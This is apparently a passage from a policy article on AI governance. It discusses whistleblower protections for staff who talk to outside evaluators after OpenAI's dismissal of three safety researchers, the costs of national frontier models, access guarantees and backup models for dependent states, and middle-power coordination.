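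### Why outside auditors need protected channels

Illinois's audits, the accord with Trump and Amodei's third principle all rely on outsiders to examine a company's internal workings. An auditor can read the files it receives but usually needs an employee to explain which are missing. A dispute at OpenAI suggests that telling an auditor this can be risky for the employee.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026). Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, the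 evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and a researcher who leaked the design of an unreleased model could do real damage. But even if OpenAI was right about all three researchers, their colleagues have learned that talking to an outside evaluator may lead to dismissal, and they don't know exactly where the limit is. The three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Evaluators would not learn what employees withheld for this reason.

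Existing law gives whistleblowers only limited protection. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a grave danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. It doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. A report that a developer had refused a hospital to please a large customer would probably not qualify either, since the law covers only catastrophic risks and breaches of its own requirements.

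To create a protected channel, a law could name licensed evaluators as lawful recipients of information, state what employees may tell them without asking a manager, and forbid punishment for disclosures made in good faith. In return, evaluators would have to keep trade secrets and face penalties for leaks. The arrangement would increase the risk of espionage, because one more organisation would hold sensitive information. Companies already accept this risk with their financial auditors. If the law also covered access decisions, an evaluator could compare a developer's published criteria with the applications the developer had refused.

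### Why most countries can't build their own frontier model

An American law of this kind would still leave a bank in Jakarta dependent on American officials. Indonesia's government could try to build its own model instead, but Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that this is unrealistic for nearly every country. The table gives their estimates, which they describe as uncertain.

| Item | Estimated cost |
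|---|---|
| Training one frontier model in late 2027 | $1–3 billion |
| A cluster of 100,000 AI processors | $3–5 billion, plus 130–180 megawatts of power |
| A one-gigawatt AI data centre | Nearly $40 billion |
| Domestic computers to run existing models for government and infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Staff and facilities to test and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
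| Adapting an open-weight model to a national language | Less than $10 million |

The first three costs recur, because the price of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, roughly a thirtieth of what a frontier cluster uses. Even the United Arab Emirates, which has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, still depends on American chips and has accepted limits on its cooperation with China.

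Better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so matching a model two years later takes roughly an eighth as much. A determined country can therefore build a model that lags behind the most advanced ones. Such a model can sort security alerts and review code, but attackers may have a better one.

### A layered strategy for dependent states

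Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining several cheaper forms of protection, including negotiated guarantees of access like those countries seek for energy and defence supplies. An agreement would set out the grounds for cutting off a model, require consultation beforehand and provide a remedy if the supplier broke its terms. This measure does the most for accountability of any they propose, because a foreign government would gain the right to demand an explanation. Its weakness is that governments may not trust the guarantee. The United States long kept the ability to deny civilian users its satellite navigation system in a crisis, and Europe built Galileo at great expense despite decades of alliance.

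The Netherlands and Taiwan have strong bargaining positions because the Dutch company ASML leads the world in the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates the manufacture of those chips. But the Washington think tank Brookings points out that American export rules cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology, so the Netherlands would have somewhat less freedom to use ASML's machines as leverage than the company's market position suggests.

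The other measures limit the damage if a guarantee fails. A government can run models for its most sensitive work on computers within its own borders, and it can keep copies of open-weight models in reserve. Woodward and Rogoyski want critical organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and to practise switching to the reserve model. A government also needs the hardware to run its reserve models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its developer recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run it. Governments should download models in advance, because the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in July. In a June memorandum, the US president similarly told American national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep control of their own systems.

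Small states can share the expense. Members of the European Union already pool supercomputers, and in 2026 the United Arab Emirates financed one in India that runs on American chips. States that share a supercomputer need rules about who can use it first during an attack.

Woodward and Rogoyski also warn governments not to neglect basic security, since a poor country will almost certainly get more protection from patching systems and changing default passwords than from training a model. This advice weakens the case for expensive national projects but doesn't settle the complaint about access, because an organisation with good basic security still can't find the subtle flaws that Mythos finds.

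### Whether middle powers can negotiate together

Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, argues that countries other than the United States and China can either align with one of those two or coordinate with each other. A country that aligns would offer energy, data or favourable treatment in exchange for access to AI models. Alignment brings benefits, but it does not guarantee access to the newest model in a crisis.

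Governments would coordinate by building on an existing network for sharing information about AI risks, whose members include Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya. They could set up joint teams to respond to attacks and prepare private lines of communication, with Switzerland, Singapore or Britain as host. They could also bargain with the developers as a bloc, since AI companies want foreign customers to trust them and want to avoid a disaster that disrupts every market at once. If twenty governments promised to buy only from suppliers that guarantee notice, developers would find that harder to ignore than a request from one government.

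In the autumn, 20 countries and the EU took the first joint step by calling for measures to control frontier models. Norway and Finland led the group, which also included Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that Britain did not sign, though its prime minister, Andy Burnham, had promised to lead work on a global agreement.

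The main difficulty is that a country with good connections can often get a better deal alone, and it may fear losing that deal if it joins a public campaign. Britain is absent, and that same month its minister persuaded Washington, without a bloc's help, to restore access for British testers. Kenya has no such connections and needs the bloc much more, but the bloc's bargaining power depends on its richer members staying in.
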